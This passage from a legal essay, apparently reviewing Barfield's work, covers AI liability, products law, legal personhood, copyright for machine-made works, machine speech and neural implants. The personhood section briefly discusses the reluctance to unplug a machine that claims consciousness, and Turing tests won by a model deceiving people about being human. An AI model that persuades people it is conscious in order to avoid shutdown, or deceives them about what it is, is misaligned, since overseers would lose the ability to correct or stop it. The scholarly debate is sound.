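The loop model fits machines that hold a quantity steady. A delivery robot has several such loops, for its speed, its steering and its distance from the kerb. If its learned vision system fails to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat, the speed loop still works perfectly, keeping the robot at the 6 km/h set for a clear pavement. An engineer could use Barfield's diagram to show that the fault lay in the sensing and not in the brakes, which would help a court decide whose records to examine, but the diagram would not explain why the vision system failed to recognise the pedestrian.

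Language models fit Barfield's control-loop description less well. During training, an algorithm compares a model's output with a target or a reward and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. But when someone later asks the model for advice about a medicine, there is usually no stored correct answer to compare with its reply. When a model writes software and runs tests on it, the tests are closer to a set point, because a failed test works as an error signal, though they may not cover what the user cares about. Barfield accepts that systems without an identifiable control structure are harder to describe in his terms, and that most AI systems have many more loops than his examples.

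Products liability has a similar difficulty. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticises the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, for defining a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This definition works for an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate after certain physical triggers, but works badly for AI software, because its maker may never have formed an intention about the particular answer that caused the harm. The Jarvis rule could therefore be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a van.

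### Should liability depend on a defect at all?

The doubt about products liability that Lord Hodge raises in his foreword to Barfield's handbook is strongest for autonomous systems. Suppose a robot fails to detect one pedestrian in ten million and breaks that person's ankle, but its maker tested it thoroughly and no competitor does better. The pedestrian would find it difficult to show that the robot was defective or the maker careless. Hodge thinks courts or legislatures may need new rules on both causation and the basis of liability. Rachum-Twaig (2020) is more pessimistic and concludes that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate for AI-based robots.

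Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, has much more faith in the existing rules. He argues against strict liability for all AI harms because the risks vary so much, from those of an AI-enabled treadmill to those of an AI demolition robot. He also argues that negligence and products liability have long coped with new technologies, that legislation can deal with potential catastrophes, and that insurance can cover most of the rest. Finally, he thinks no current theory of tort law could justify a separate regime just for AI. These arguments do little to challenge Barfield's 2021 paper, which sorts cases between the existing theories and doesn't propose strict liability for all of them. They answer Hodge better, although the pedestrian with the broken ankle may have to claim on their own insurance.

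Insurance complicates the case for making companies pay regardless of fault. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that such a rule would duplicate insurance people already have, and could cost them more than the extra safety is worth. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would ask who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. He accepts such liability for some physical injuries but not for AI financial advice, because a market crash hits everyone at once and can't be insured against. Hodge had the same worry about finance. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also want different rules for different uses and harms in *Untangling AI Liability*.

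Logue's questions seem more useful than asking whether something counts as AI. Applying them would favour making the company pay for the pedestrian's ankle injury, since it can improve the robot and spread the cost over every delivery. Barfield's loop could help answer the first question by showing which part would have to change, and so which company could change it.

Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone an inadequate and in some respects perverse way to govern the most capable AI models, because society relies on their developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers do so.

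### Product or service

Strict products liability applies only to products, and software is hard to classify. In their handbook chapter, Barfield and Barfield ask whether software is a product, which would make its maker strictly liable for defects, or a service, which would require the injured person to show professional misconduct.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, as Failure First notes in an overview for robot makers. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive also eases the black box problem by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. The court may also presume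 a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules let a claimant win without explaining how the system works, and they give companies a reason to explain it themselves.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone whose benefits a program like MiDAS had wrongly stopped. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which leaves most such claims to national law.

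American law is less settled. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), a state court in Los Angeles ruled that social media platforms are not products, while in related litigation another court asked whether the features that allegedly caused the harm resembled physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. The lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see this as a shift from treating an AI platform as a service to treating it as a product. The trial court ruled before anyone had proved the facts, and other judges don't have to follow its decision.

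Congress could settle the question nationally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

The judge in Garcia separated the app's design from the words it produced, a distinction close to the Barfields' question about which part of an algorithm matters. But one of the alleged defects was a failure to check users' ages, which a jury can judge without knowing how a language model works. A plaintiff who claimed that the model itself should have answered differently would need the kind of technical evidence that Barfield wants courts to learn to use.

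## Rights, ownership and legal personhood

Technical evidence about a machine helps an injured person only if there is someone to sue. Barfield and Barfield report that if deep learning produced the algorithm and no human wrote it, there may be "no legal person to hold liable" unless the law makes the system itself a legal person.

The gap is narrower than this suggests, because a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot can sue its maker, seller and owner, whoever wrote its software. It is harder to find a rule that makes one of them pay if the robot had no defect and everyone took care. Making the robot a legal person adds a defendant but doesn't supply that rule, since a court would still have to decide what duties a robot owes to people on the pavement.

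### What Barfield concludes about personhood

In the preface to *Cyber-Humans* (2015), his book about people merging with intelligent machines, Barfield recalls writing papers on human rights for AI before he went to law school. He says that machines have not yet reached the level of cognitive development needed to argue for personhood. He asks, without answering, whether societies should extend political rights to machines that reach human levels of intelligence or whether it would be prudent to refuse.

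Barfield gives a fuller answer later in the book, where he says he thinks sentience matters more than intelligence. He expects a machine to claim to be conscious by the end of this century. He would have no problem unplugging a machine that was smarter than him but clearly not conscious, but would find it difficult if the machine had convinced him that it was conscious and no threat to humanity. He compares this choice to the debate over the death penalty. He ends by suggesting that the U.S. Constitution may need an amendment to give personhood to an AI that passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or some other relevant test.

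Barfield therefore sees no case for personhood yet, but thinks there could be one for a conscious machine. His argument is weak on how anyone would recognise such a machine. In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to act like a person. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. If passing the Turing test were enough, GPT-4.5 might have qualified for constitutional rights.

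Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, points out that the test measures whether a machine can deceive people, not whether it is aware. He borrows Neil Richards and William Smart's term "android fallacy" for the temptation to credit a system with moral agency because it behaves socially. Barfield's standard of being convinced is open to the same mistake, since a language model can write a moving account of its feelings whether or not it has any.

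Chesterman's chapter is a draft for *Law, Ethics, and Superintelligence*, which Barfield is editing with Marc Blitz. Chesterman and Barfield have fairly similar views about the distant future, since Chesterman would reconsider his position if a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

### A defendant or a shield

Whether it is wrong to unplug a machine is a separate question from who pays when it injures someone. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Lawmakers create fictional persons, such as companies, because they are useful. Human beings exist whatever the law says, and the law only recognises them. A robot could become a fictional person to simplify its insurance and accounts, even if nobody thought it could suffer.

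The European Parliament suggested something similar in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not mention the idea in its AI strategy of April 2018.

Supporters usually want a limited form of personhood. The law professor Ryan Abbott, whom Heller quotes, thinks full personality would be clearly inappropriate, because anyone could then create AI voters to win an election. But he adds that children have different rights from adults, and that no company has all the rights of a human being. In Barfield and Pagallo's 2018 handbook, Robert van den Hoven van Genderen similarly ties a robot's legal status to the job it does. Thomas Burri's chapter in the same book is about the EU's internal market, where if one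 member state created an AI person, the others might have to recognise it.

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to or currently should. His main objection is that personhood would protect people who should be liable. A company is made up of humans, and courts can usually trace its decisions to some of them. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to seek compensation from the car, which would have no assets.

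Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The argument would have been much harder to dismiss if the chatbot had been a legal person.

Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, replies that this debate confuses a legal person, which has rights and duties of its own, with an "accountable agent", which can make binding deals for someone else without being a person. The EU acted for almost two decades without legal personality. Roman slaves were not legal persons either, but they could do business with a *peculium*, money or property that the head of the household granted them. Pagallo dismisses full personhood for today's robots as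 nonsense, but thinks that registers, insurance or a modern peculium might make them accountable in business. He wants governments to find out by experiment, as Japan has done in special zones for testing robots.

In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield is close to this position on contracts. He notes that software agents can already bind the people they act for, and expects the law of agency, which governs human representatives, to cover more intelligent machines too. Agency law works less well for machines when something goes wrong. A human agent who exceeds their authority is generally liable, but a machine without assets can't pay.

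Pagallo's distinction doesn't remove the danger that a robot could shield a company from liability. Suppose a delivery company gives each robot a fund of €20,000 and owes nothing beyond that. A pedestrian with losses of €15,000 recovers the full amount, but one with losses of €200,000 recovers only a tenth, even though the robot isn't a legal person. Chesterman notes that Pagallo himself has called the peculium a sort of "proto-limited liability company".

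The victim's compensation depends on the size of the fund, the insurance, and whether the owner has to pay the rest. If the owner remains fully liable and has enough insurance, personhood adds almost nothing. Otherwise, it could leave the victim worse off. This supports Chesterman's short-term advice to make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for potential harms.

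Some legislatures, including Idaho's in 2022 and Utah's in 2024, have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Elsewhere, courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation, according to *AI as Legal Persons* by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor. Alexander and colleagues expect pressure to grant personhood to grow as people become attached to robot companions and want to marry them or leave them money, since the law does not allow either with an object.

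### Who owns what a machine makes

In his 2020 essay, Barfield finds it "quite reasonable" that the programmer, or at least the owner of the software or computer, should own a poem or painting that an algorithm produces. He sees a harder problem when an algorithm creates something on its own, because patent and copyright law do not allow a non-human owner. This is not quite right, since companies routinely own patents and copyrights. The problem comes from the rule about who can be an author or inventor.

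Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested that rule in several countries. He applied to register the copyright in a picture, naming his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges noted, among other things, that the act ties the length of a copyright to the author's life and provides for the author's widow or widower. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

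Thaler also sought patents for a food container and a flashing light, which he said a system called DABUS had invented. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit.

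These rulings support Barfield's view that an autonomous work has no eligible author, and the British one counts against giving inventions to whoever owns the machine. They leave his other candidate, the programmer, in a better position than the owner. Thaler argued late in the copyright case that building and using the machine made him the author, but the American judges refused to consider this because he had given up the point earlier. Since 1988, British copyright law has treated the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author, though the government has consulted on abolishing this rule.

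It may also be fine for some works to have no owner. Copyright is meant to give people an incentive to create, and a machine can produce works without one. The company that pays for the machine might need an incentive, but it can already own the copyright in the software and charge people to use it.

*Cyber-Humans* also covers copyright in the machine's own program, which Barfield calls part of an artificially intelligent "brain". In *Apple v. Franklin*, a federal appeals court held that copyright protects operating systems and programs stored on chips. Barfield thinks this ruling would help an AI that claimed rights over its own thoughts and memories. That seems unlikely, because the copyright belongs to the software's owner, who may copy, sell or delete the program.

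### When a machine speaks

Barfield and Barfield ask which lines of code should receive First Amendment protection when a machine produces speech, or whether a court should consider only the machine's output. American courts have sometimes treated code itself as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was a form of expression, but upheld an order against posting the program online because of what the program could do.

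Identifying the lines of code that produce speech is nearly impossible in a learned system, because many of the same numbers inside the model help produce every sentence. Examining the output is more practical.

The best argument for protecting machine speech is that free speech law protects listeners as well as speakers. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, who wrote the First Amendment chapter in the 2018 handbook, made this argument in a 2016 article, *Siri-ously?*. A government that could censor machines could keep ideas from people who want to hear them. Tim Wu argues in *Machine Speech*, which the Barfields cite, that courts should instead ask what the output is for and withhold protection when it mainly performs a task. Otherwise, a company could resist ordinary safety rules by calling whatever its product does speech.

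The Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, faced this question in 2025. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

### Algorithms inside the body

Barfield observes in the 2020 essay that people with pacemakers, or with implants that help them hear or see, already have algorithms working inside them. He also mentions research on an artificial hippocampus, a replacement for a part of the brain involved in memory. He asks whether someone could edit a person's memories, or send a commercial or political advertisement directly into the brain over a wireless connection. He wants the law to address such possibilities but doesn't propose a rule.

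Unlike a robot, a person with an implant is already a legal person, so the question is how far their rights extend to the device. *Cyber-Humans* discusses Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who wears an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. After a long dispute, the British authorities accepted a passport photo that shows the antenna. Barfield convincingly suggests that trying to pull it off could be assault and battery under existing law, since courts have held that touching someone's cane may be battery.

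In an interview with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Barfield asks whether the property that an enhanced mind creates belongs to the person, the hardware manufacturer or the software designer. The Thaler decisions suggest that, unless the person has signed their rights away, they own it because they are still a human author. Barfield also wants safety regulation, and notes that the Food and Drug Administration already regulates many implants as medical devices.

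Security is a more immediate problem. *Cyborg Law* (2017), a blog post about an article with Barfield as lead author, identifies the hacking of medical prostheses as a danger. That year the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for dealing with security flaws.

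Barfield also points out in *Cyber-Humans* that copying an AI's software without permission would infringe copyright, but copying a person's thoughts with a brain scanner would not. He adds that "maybe we need to change the law".

Several legislatures have since done so through privacy law. In 2024 Colorado added neural data (measurements of nervous system activity) to the sensitive information that companies need consent to use, but only when they use it to identify people. California passed a law the same year that lets people limit what businesses do with neural data, whether or not it is used for identification. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Chile had gone further in 2021 by protecting brain activity in its constitution. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data its headset had collected from a former senator.

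These American laws cover information that leaves the brain, but Barfield's most alarming examples involve information that enters it. A company that altered someone's memory without permission would probably face a claim for battery. But a patient might agree to advertising, through a clause in the small print, in return for a cheaper implant, and a law about collecting brain data would not clearly stop that.
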